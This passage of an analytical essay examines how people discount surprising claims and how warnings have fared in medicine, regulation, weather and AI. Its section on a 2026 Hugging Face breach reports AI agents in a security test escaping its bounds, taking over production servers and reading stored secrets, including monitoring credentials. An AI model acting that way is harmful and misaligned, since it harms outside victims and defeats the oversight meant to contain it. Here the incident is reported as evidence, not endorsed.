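The fall did not clearly replicate. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people from an online labour market, unexpected claims lowered the ratings by only 0.2 points, and the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. Expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51 points.

A third experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Some participants read an expected or an unexpected claim and then a neutral claim by the same speaker, for example that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They rated the neutral claim 0.64 points less convincing, on a scale out of 10, when the first claim was unexpected. So a surprising claim can also make a speaker's next claim less convincing, even on a different subject. A listener who finds Amodei's forecast about swarms absurd may become more doubtful of the facts he reports.

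The participants had no proof that the unexpected claims were false. In the experiments where people rated such claims before learning who had made them, the average rating was 3.0 or 4.3 out of 10, so people found the claims doubtful but not ridiculous. Collins and colleagues point out that the effect could therefore be very common, because we hear many more claims that we doubt than claims we know to be wrong.

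Some participants went further and treated an unreliable speaker's claim as evidence that the claim was false. Learning that such a speaker had made a claim lowered people's ratings of how convincing it was by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in another. This is rarely justified. For example, a drug addict would probably recommend Valium for a cough whether or not it worked, so the recommendation is little evidence either way.

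### When is caution a bias?

Yaniv and Milyavsky favour the explanation that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. This would make some egocentric discounting reasonable. For example, a doctor who has examined a patient should not move their estimate halfway towards a stranger's guess.

However, people also favour estimates they have no reasons for, as long as they believe the estimates are their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. In the second round, the researchers secretly swapped some answers, so that a participant's real estimate appeared as another person's advice and a different number appeared as the participant's own. Most participants didn't notice. If they had relied on the reasons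 behind their original estimate, they should have moved most of the way back to it. Instead they moved 39% of the way in the first experiment and between 22% and 29% in the other three.

Perhaps people quickly invent reasons for whatever number they see under their own name. Trouche and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking participants in the last experiment to answer as fast as possible, and these participants discounted no less. But they still took 5.4 seconds per answer, compared with 6.3, so they had time to invent a reason.

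Trouche and colleagues argue that the caution is adaptive. Unlike our own perception, what other people tell us is sometimes meant to deceive, so it is safer to resist it by default unless there is a good argument or a reason to trust them. They call this vigilant conservatism. The policy is plausible in general, especially for someone hearing a company talk about its own product. But it is a poor defence of what people did in these experiments, where the adviser was another participant with nothing to gain. The evidence for this explanation is also indirect, since the experiments mostly count against other explanations.

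Trust does make a large difference. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) asked people to estimate the number of coins in photographs of a glass. Participants moved their estimates 51% of the way towards those of an adviser whom the researchers described as trained, and 20% towards those of an untrained one. In another of their studies, participants knew nothing about the adviser, so they had no evidence that the adviser was worse than they were. They still rated their confidence in themselves at 3.4 out of 6 and their trust in the advice at 2.2. The advice was always within 20% of the true number, while participants' own estimates were too low on average.

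Discounting advice is reasonable if the listener has reason to think that their own estimate is better or that the adviser has a motive to mislead. It is a bias if the only evidence against the adviser is the disagreement itself and the listener hasn't asked how good their own estimate was. The students who dated historical events clearly showed this bias. Their first answers were off by about 70 years. If the events were spread evenly over the 300 years, a student who knew nothing and always gave the middle year would have been off by 75 on average. Yet the students kept their first answers about two times in five, though fewer than one in 20 of those answers was exactly right.

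People do take their own ignorance into account, though. In a second experiment by Yaniv and Milyavsky, students who knew more gave their own estimate a weight of 0.83, while those who knew less gave theirs 0.60. But both groups gave their own estimate more than equal weight, which would have been 0.33 because each student had two pieces of advice.

It seems better to make a first estimate before hearing the experts, and then to treat it as one opinion among several. Yaniv and Milyavsky describe a study in which people who formed their own opinion before hearing two advisers were more accurate than people who saw the question and the advice together. Trouche and colleagues, however, describe an experiment in which people who had not yet formed an estimate weighed others' opinions with little bias.

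### How two careful listeners drift apart

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing view and reject evidence that doesn't. Even listeners who apply Bayes' rule correctly can show it, because they may come to doubt a source who disagrees with them. They may then also distrust that source on questions where the listeners started with the same view.

Suppose two listeners disagree about whether AI agents could take over a large part of the internet. The sceptic puts the chance at 20% and the worrier at 80%. A warner says the agents could, and a reassurer says they couldn't. Both listeners start out 60% confident that each speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker always tells the truth, and an unreliable one picks one of the two answers at random.

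The two statements cancel out, so neither listener's estimate moves. But their trust does. For the sceptic, the probability of hearing this pair of statements breaks down as follows:

- The warner is reliable and the reassurer isn't: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.024
- The reassurer is reliable and the warner isn't: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.096
- Neither is reliable: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and a worrier thinks there is an 80% chance. Both give each of two independent sources a 60% chance of being reliable. A reliable source tells the truth, and an unreliable one is equally likely to say "dangerous" or "safe". One source then warns that the system is dangerous, and the other says it is safe. They can't both be reliable, because they contradict each other. The sceptic gives this pair of reports a total probability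 of 0.16, of which 0.024 comes from the case where the warner is reliable. The sceptic's trust in the warner therefore falls to 0.024/0.16, or 15%, while trust in the reassurer stays at 60%. The worrier's trust in the warner stays at 60%, and trust in the reassurer falls to 15%.

Now the same two speakers disagree about a different question, such as whether a new model can design a dangerous virus. Neither listener has any idea, so both start at 50%. After both hear the same words, the same calculation with the new levels of trust puts the sceptic at about 28% and the worrier at about 72%.

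If the sceptic's first estimate of 20% was only a guess, the sceptic has judged a person by a guess about AI, and then used that judgement to answer a different question.

An observable outcome corrects the listeners' trust in each source. If agents did take over a large part of the internet, both listeners would put their trust in the warner at 75% and in the reassurer at zero, whatever they had believed before.

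### From trivia to forecasts of AI harm

Most of these experiments are very different from warnings about AI. The participants were often students, the advisers were anonymous, and participants lost at most a small bonus for a wrong answer.

The closest comparison comes from medicine. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) asked 157 British family doctors to estimate the chance that each of 20 invented patients had bowel cancer. The doctors then saw the estimate from a validated risk calculator and could revise their own. On average, they moved 54% of the way to the calculator's estimate, more than people usually move in trivia experiments. They also moved further when the calculator's estimate was further from their own, and this increase slowed only slightly when the gap was large. Experienced doctors in an earlier study had said they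 ignored the calculator when its estimate conflicted with theirs, so people may not describe their own caution accurately.

The average again combines opposite responses. The doctors ignored the calculator in 29% of cases, adopted its figure outright in 27%, and ended up near the middle in only 12%.

This suggests that a serious subject doesn't by itself make people dismiss estimates far from their own. But the calculator's developers had used the records of 2.5 million patients and tested it on another large group. Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction that way, and the calculator's estimates weren't meant to sell anything. Expertise doesn't guarantee openness to other estimates. Pálfi and colleagues cite a study in which national security professionals moved only 15% to 30% of the way towards an algorithm's estimates, even on subjects outside their expertise.

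People may give warnings more weight when the subject is uncertain. Bailey and colleagues found that people who knew nothing useful about an adviser moved 55% of the way towards the adviser's estimate on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasts of share prices, and 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer. This should help warnings about AI with listeners who have no firm view yet, but less with people who have already taken a side, since confident people move less.

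The lack of feedback probably matters more than the stakes. In an experiment that Pálfi and colleagues describe, participants learned the right answer after each question and came to give a good adviser's estimates a weight of 52% and a poor adviser's 26%. Without feedback, people can judge an adviser by little except reputation and how far the advice is from their own view. Open disagreement between experts can make this worse. Yaniv and Milyavsky cite research finding that public debate about a health risk lowers trust in all the experts, so people fall back on their own opinion.

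We expect people to judge others' estimates by their own more for AI than for trivia, although no experiment described here tested this directly. The problem is likely to be worst for forecasts about the 2030s. A forecaster who also predicts what will happen next year gives listeners something else to judge by.

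## How have alarming claims fared in other fields?

Nobody can yet check most forecasts about AI, but researchers have counted how thousands of startling claims turned out in medicine, economics and weather forecasting. These counts test the rule that a listener should adjust a surprisingly large claim down towards what they already expected.

### Very large effects in medical trials

In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (2012), Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis searched the Cochrane database, a collection of reviews that pool trials of the same treatment. They looked for trials in which treated patients were at least five times as likely to benefit, or to be harmed, as the comparison group. About 16% of some 85,000 topics had such a trial. For 500 of these topics, the researchers compared the very large result with the pooled result of all the trials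 on that topic.

When the startling trial was the first one published, pooling it with other trials made the effect smaller in 90% of cases. The median odds ratio (the odds of the outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it) fell from 11.88 to 4.20. If 20% of patients recover without a drug, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that 75% recover with it, and 4.20 means that 51% do. When the startling trial was a later one, pooling made the effect smaller in 98% of cases, and the median odds ratio fell from 10.02 to 2.60.

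The drug in this example still works, so people who dismissed the startling trial would also have been wrong. On a logarithmic scale, the median pooled estimate was about 58% as large as the first trials' effect and 41% as large as the later trials' effect. A reader who moved halfway from "no effect" towards the startling figure would have been roughly right. Halfway may still be slightly too far, because the pooled figures include the startling trial itself.

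Small trials explain much of the shrinking. Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012) reports that the median startling first trial had only 18 events, such as deaths or recoveries. If 15 of these happen in one group and 3 in an equally large one, the ratio is five to one, but moving three events from the first group to the second makes it two to one. Trials on topics without any very large effect were no larger, though, with a median of 14 events. Most trials were small enough for luck to matter, and Pereira and colleagues picked out the ones with extreme results.

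This is an example of the optimizer's curse, so the study is good evidence that large estimates should be adjusted downward, but not that the people who report them are dishonest.

In 46 of the 500 topics, the effect stayed very large after the results were pooled, with strong statistical support. None of the 46 concerned deaths. According to StatsChat's *Use this new treatment while it still works* (2012), they included alarms that stop children wetting the bed. In the whole database, the researchers found one treatment that greatly reduced deaths and raised no major concerns about the evidence. It was a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing.

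Early evidence seems especially prone to exaggeration. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* compared small and large trials of the same treatments. On average, small trials would have made a useless drug appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 15%. For small trials published before the first large one, the figure was 19%.

### Forecasters who call the crash

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement, so someone who has done it may not be a good person to ask about the next one. They derived this from a model of forecasting, and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

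A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two forecasters predict how far economic growth will be from its usual rate. The actual difference has a spread of 1 percentage point, and each forecaster sees a hint whose error also has a spread of 1 point. The shrinkage formula gives a best forecast of half what the hint suggests. The cautious forecaster reports that half, while the bold one reports the hint in full. Suppose a boom is growth more than 2 points above the usual rate, which happens about 228 times in 10,000.

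| In 10,000 forecasts | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.7 points | 1 point |
| Booms predicted | 23 | 790 |
| Predicted booms that happened | 14 | 145 |
| Booms missed | 214 | 83 |

The bold forecaster is less accurate overall but correctly predicts ten times as many booms. If the two types are equally common, most people famous for predicting a boom are of the less accurate type. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* likewise explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions.

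The bold forecaster is still more useful if the event is a disaster and preparing for it is cheap, because he misses 83 disasters and the cautious forecaster misses 214. A listener who knows how he forecasts can also halve his figures to get the cautious forecast. Halving the cautious forecaster's figures would be a mistake, because she has already halved them.

The field data are the weakest part of Denrell and Fang's evidence. A critic on the blog Daily Speculations points out that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and three years can't contain many extreme events. The laboratory results and the model don't depend on that period.

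### 88 alleged false alarms

The best-known evidence that people worry too much about false alarms comes from Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a health or environmental risk needlessly, and checked each against reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the government had acted and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the suspected risk didn't exist.

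| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
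| False alarm | 4 | swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced.

Their count can't support that much. The warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, but they don't count it as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but not for estimating how often warnings are true. Among the settled cases, the risk was real in 28 and false in 4. If all 11 alarms that didn't lead to regulation were also false, counting them would raise the share of false alarms from 13% to 35%.

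Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, the researchers treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

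How they chose the cases matters even more. Most came from a few critics of regulation, who had picked them as examples of overreaction in lists such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. If at least 28 of these examples were real dangers, that is a good reason to distrust the critics' lists. But it is very weak evidence of how likely the next warning is to be true, because the 88 cases were not a random sample of all warnings.

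The European Environment Agency's other cases have the opposite problem. Its first volume, from 2001, covered only hazards that people had warned about and governments had ignored. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

A smaller study by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had identified as public controversies. Lawless's book appeared in 1977, before the truth about many of them was clear, so he couldn't have chosen them for how they turned out. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. That is a much higher rate of false alarms than Hansen and Tickner found, though 31 cases are too few for a precise rate.

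None of these counts directly contradicts the medical results, because they record whether a danger existed, not whether it was as large as the warning implied. For example, Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The same government assessment found that most forests were not then known to be harmed. Someone who had warned that acid rain would destroy most American forests would have been right that there was a danger but wrong about its size.

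Warnings can also be too mild. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and several colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to choose the less dramatic estimate, partly because their profession values restraint. More of the predictions the group discussed had turned out too low than too high, but the group selected these examples and did not count all predictions. If the group is right, people who discount climate scientists' estimates are often lowering figures that are already too low.

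### Why past warnings are hard to count

A warning that people heed may prevent the harm and then look false. In the late 1970s, Americans debated a ban on nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, because scientists had found that they can form substances known to cause cancer. The government kept nitrites legal because they also prevent botulism, but it required producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances. Two critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

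Counting disasters can badly understate how many warnings were right. Suppose 50 of 100 warnings describe real dangers, and governments act on 40 of those and prevent the harm. Only ten disasters happen, so a historian who counted disasters would conclude that 90 of the warnings had been false.

Warners can abuse this point, since anybody whose disaster fails to arrive can say that the warning prevented it. Looking at places where nobody acted can help test that claim. In 1976 the US government planned to vaccinate its whole population of 200 million against swine flu, and reached about 40 million. The feared epidemic didn't come, but the vaccine can't be the reason, because the virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

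The other problem is that false alarms often leave no record. After a disaster, investigators look for people who had warned of it, but hardly anyone investigates a disaster that never happened unless the government spent heavily preparing for it, as it did for swine flu. A collection of famous warnings will therefore make warnings look more accurate than they are. Lawless's list reduces this problem but still omits alarms that never became controversies.

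These two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. The best remedy is a complete list of warnings compiled before anyone knows the outcomes, like the one weather forecasters have.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and many forecasters fear that this leads people to ignore later warnings. Researchers mostly found no such effect for hurricanes, floods or tornadoes until the late 2000s, when some evidence for it began to appear.

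Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. They allowed for differences in tornado strength, tornado frequency and how early the warnings came. However, they didn't observe whether people took shelter.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of each storm about what they had done. The odds that people had taken some protective action were about 18% lower for every additional 10 percentage points in their county's false-alarm rate. But people didn't seem to know that rate. About 65% of them rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, and their ratings were nearly unrelated to the real figure. False alarms may have made people complacent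 without their noticing how common the alarms were, or some other difference between counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in four surveys in the southeastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur. They found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people had acted on a warning. Their data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 6% in the odds of acting for every 10-point rise in the false-alarm rate. The studies covered different regions and asked different questions, and Trainor and colleagues collected their data before phone alerts became common.

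Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. One explanation is that people who take shelter are more likely to remember that the tornado didn't come. When the researchers asked people how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess those warnings. People mostly felt relief and gratitude when a tornado didn't appear, and no more anger than when they were under a warning. People's predictions of their own behavior are weaker evidence than what they did.

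Failing to warn can damage trust too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed events to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to the next warning. Forecasters can rarely reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Since 2012, a smaller share of American tornado warnings have been false alarms, but forecasters have also warned of a smaller share of tornadoes.

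How forecasters word their warnings may matter more than how often the warnings are wrong. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability. Lowering the rate of false alarms had no significant effect on compliance. Someone told there is a 25% chance of a tornado has no reason to feel misled if it doesn't come.

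So false alarms may make people somewhat less responsive, but the effect is uncertain and much weaker than in the fable. It may be stronger for warnings that ask for expensive action against something nobody has seen. Sheltering from a tornado, by contrast, usually takes less than an hour, and people know that tornadoes exist because they see them on the news.

### Which claims held up?

Replication is the best-supported of the features that distinguished true claims from false ones. The warning about the MMR vaccine began with a study of 12 children, and a series of large studies then found no link with autism. Replication can also be quick. In 1976, British researchers gave the swine flu virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. American officials knew of the British result but went ahead with vaccination.

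Knowing how a harm would happen helps only if somebody has checked that the mechanism applies to the case in question. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that doesn't seem to occur in humans, but nobody could have known that when the US began requiring warning labels in 1977. The fear of swine flu rested partly on theories that major epidemics came every 11 years and that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. These theories were based on patterns in a few past epidemics and didn't explain why the virus would spread this time.

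Mazur found that warnings were more likely to be true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a citizens' group. They were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of health scares. Hyped warnings were neither more nor less likely to be true than others. These findings give some support for judging a warning by its source, and they count against dismissing one because it has been hyped. There are exceptions, such as *Silent Spring*, which warned about the pesticide DDT. Rachel Carson wrote it as a journalist, not from a research institution.

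A false alarm does more harm when people can't undo the precaution, though this has no bearing on whether the warning is true. The US government could drop the saccharin labels when the evidence changed. It couldn't undo 40 million vaccinations, and by mid-December 1976 officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. Vaccinated people were at least five times as likely to develop it as others. Stoto (2002), in *The precautionary principle and emerging biological risks*, compares this episode with the slow response to HIV in donated blood and notes that public health officials tend to do everything or nothing.

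In 1976, one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested the middle course of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials thought this would take too long, because in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before the massive outbreaks began.

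## How have warnings about AI fared so far?

Nobody compiled a full list of warnings about AI before knowing how they turned out, so any count of how many were right depends on who picked the examples. The table below gives dated claims from each kind of source, including some that proved wrong, as examples rather than a count.

| Who and when | Claim | What others expected | Position in December 2026 |
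|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, researcher, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so we should stop training them | Hospitals went on hiring | The US had 17% more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014, and still too few |
| OpenAI on its own model, 2019 | People could misuse GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam | Critics suspected publicity | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse and released the model |
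| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI employee, and colleagues, April 2025 | AI could surpass people by 2027 | Gary Marcus called it fiction | Progress has run at 70–90% of the predicted pace |
| Gary Marcus, critic of AI hype, November 2025 (a reassurance) | AI will not match people in 2027 | Kokotajlo had just moved his own dates back | Open, but Kokotajlo has returned to 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | Most forecasters expected little effect so soon | No large effect on total employment; open until 2031 |
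| Anthropic on its own model, April 2026 | Claude Mythos is dangerously good at finding software flaws | British testers expected slower progress | Tests confirmed the skill |
| Chen Yixin, Chinese minister, 2026 | American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure | Anthropic had itself warned about the skill | The skill is real; the threat to infrastructure is unsettled |
| Satya Nadella of Microsoft, a competitor, July 2026 | Companies that use AI give away valuable knowledge | The author Mehran Gul said this need not happen | Too vague to score |
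| OpenAI on its own models, July 2026 | They broke into another company | An academic called it mainly public relations | Outside reviewers published details |
| Jacob Coxon, departing employee, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Jensen Huang said 0% | Nobody can score it yet |

Warnings from rivals are hard to grade, and Nadella's is typical. He said that customers pay for AI twice, once with money and once with the knowledge they reveal to make it useful. Hindustan Times pointed out that the warning could benefit Microsoft, which sells workplace software. Gul objected that a company running a downloadable model on its own machines shares no data with anyone. Nadella gave no date and no amount of damage, so it's hard to see what would prove him wrong.

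### GPT-2 and crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user types, but released only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

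John Thickstun of Cornell University told Hindustan Times in July 2026 that GPT-2 began a messaging campaign. In his view, the explicit message is that OpenAI's technology is dangerous, and the implicit one is that it is powerful and deserves investment. This marketing account may be partly right about GPT-2. But OpenAI feared only a modest harm from the model and never claimed that it could end the world. The company took a small precaution and dropped it when the harm didn't appear. We count the warning as a miss, though a weak one, because people who misuse a text generator rarely announce it.

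The broader objection is that AI safety advocates have raised so many false alarms that people have stopped believing them. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount such predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Years without a catastrophe count more heavily against a warner who said one was likely in those years. Suppose a listener is split 50-50 between the view that AI poses no danger and the view that it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade, spread evenly over the ten years. Three years without a catastrophe are certain on the first view and 97% likely on the second, so the listener's confidence in the second view should fall only from 50% to 49%. Now suppose the warner had claimed a 10% chance of catastrophe from every new model, and companies had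 released 20 models without one. If the warner were right, the chance of that would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so the listener's confidence in the warner's view should fall from 50% to 11%.

People who object that past warnings about AI proved wrong need examples of predictions that failed, but they seldom give any. They mostly cite calls for regulation. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043.

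Some advocates have still damaged their credibility. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. Proposing a rule isn't the same as predicting a disaster, but a listener could reasonably take the proposal as a sign of how dangerous the group thought such models were, and trust the group a little less.

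Many of the people alarmed about AI are experts in it. They could all be wrong, but past panics among laypeople are a poor guide to how likely that is. Some people, including Sarah Guo, who invests in AI companies, say that people have always expected new technology to end the world. Guo gave trains and electricity as examples. Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, which was a false alarm, but they weren't worried about humanity's survival. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but they were mostly laypeople, and physicists overwhelmingly disagreed with them.

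### Claude Mythos and the surge in software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos was dangerously good at finding software flaws. Customers would pay for that ability, so listeners had reason to wait for an outside check. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes its own check in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully control, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview took full control in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

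AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so that failure is little evidence for or against Chen's warning that such models endanger infrastructure.

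AISI, which had no product to sell, underestimated how fast AI's cyber capabilities would grow. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the second estimate, and that a newer version of Mythos later cleared all of AISI's attack simulations. In this case, a listener who discounted the source with a product to sell and relied on AISI's forecast would have been further from the truth.

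The effect on the world is harder to judge. By mid-November the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, credits AI with most of the surge, but found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The steady 1.4% share of flaws that are exploited suggests that AI has not made the typical flaw more dangerous. But the number of exploited flaws has probably about doubled, from fewer than 700 (1.4% of a total below 50,000) to about 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). That number may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws. On the other hand, recording a flaw is usually a step towards fixing it, and the same AI helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. The warning about the model's ability was right, but the evidence on how much harm has followed is mixed.

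### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know whose agent it was and reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a security test.

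Thickstun called OpenAI's account "primarily a public-relations story". Hindustan Times argued that a cybersecurity agent is supposed to look for ways to break into systems, but these agents were meant to attack only targets inside the test.

Thickstun was reasonable to suspect OpenAI's framing, because OpenAI wrote the account and chose words such as "unprecedented". But the order of events already ruled out that OpenAI had made up or greatly inflated the break-in. The victim had reported it first, to the police, without knowing who was responsible. A company that stores other people's code gains nothing by announcing a break-in.

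OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that the security firm CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's account of what the models had done, and that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, were assessing the models' behaviour. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026).

The details were more damaging than a company seeking publicity would choose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool OpenAI uses to monitor its security. According to the same article, Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their models had also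 hacked real systems during testing.

This is the best-supported warning in the table, because a listener can accept it without trusting OpenAI. The agents did limited damage, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But the incident shows that agents can escape a test and attack outsiders, which many people would have called science fiction a few years earlier.

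### Job losses

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs gave a range of one to five years from January 2026, so it could come true as late as January 2031. Early evidence is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effect on employment or economic output by October, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), a blog review of AI forecasts, gave an earlier version of Amodei's prediction 5 out of 10. It argued that entry-level jobs were disappearing fast, but that executives were cutting them because of what AI might do later. A blog's impression is weak evidence, but it is compatible with Todd's finding, since entry-level office jobs are a small part of all employment.

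If the blog is right, a warning about job losses may look true because employers acted on it. An executive who hears that AI will soon do the work of junior staff may stop hiring them, even if AI never does that work. A warning about a pollutant, by contrast, may look false because people heeded it and prevented the harm. To judge Amodei's warning fairly, one would have to know why the jobs disappeared.

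Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong in a different way. He predicted that AI would read scans better than people and assumed that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. If medical schools had taken his advice to stop training radiologists, the current shortage would be worse. This shows why it helps to separate capability forecasts, about what AI will be able to do, from harm forecasts, about the damage that will follow.

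### Did it pay to discount surprising forecasts of ability?

Capability forecasts are easier to check, because the dates many of them were made for have passed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of short-term prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI achieved.

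| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too sceptical, the superforecasters more so. The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. We would treat the four results as little more than one piece of evidence, favouring the experts by perhaps 3 or 4 to 1, because one surprise, fast progress in AI, lay behind all of them. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, which overstates the case.

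Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. AI scores on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

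Over all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, though, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and on green technology the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Discounting the experts' surprising forecasts would have helped on hydrogen but hurt on AI.

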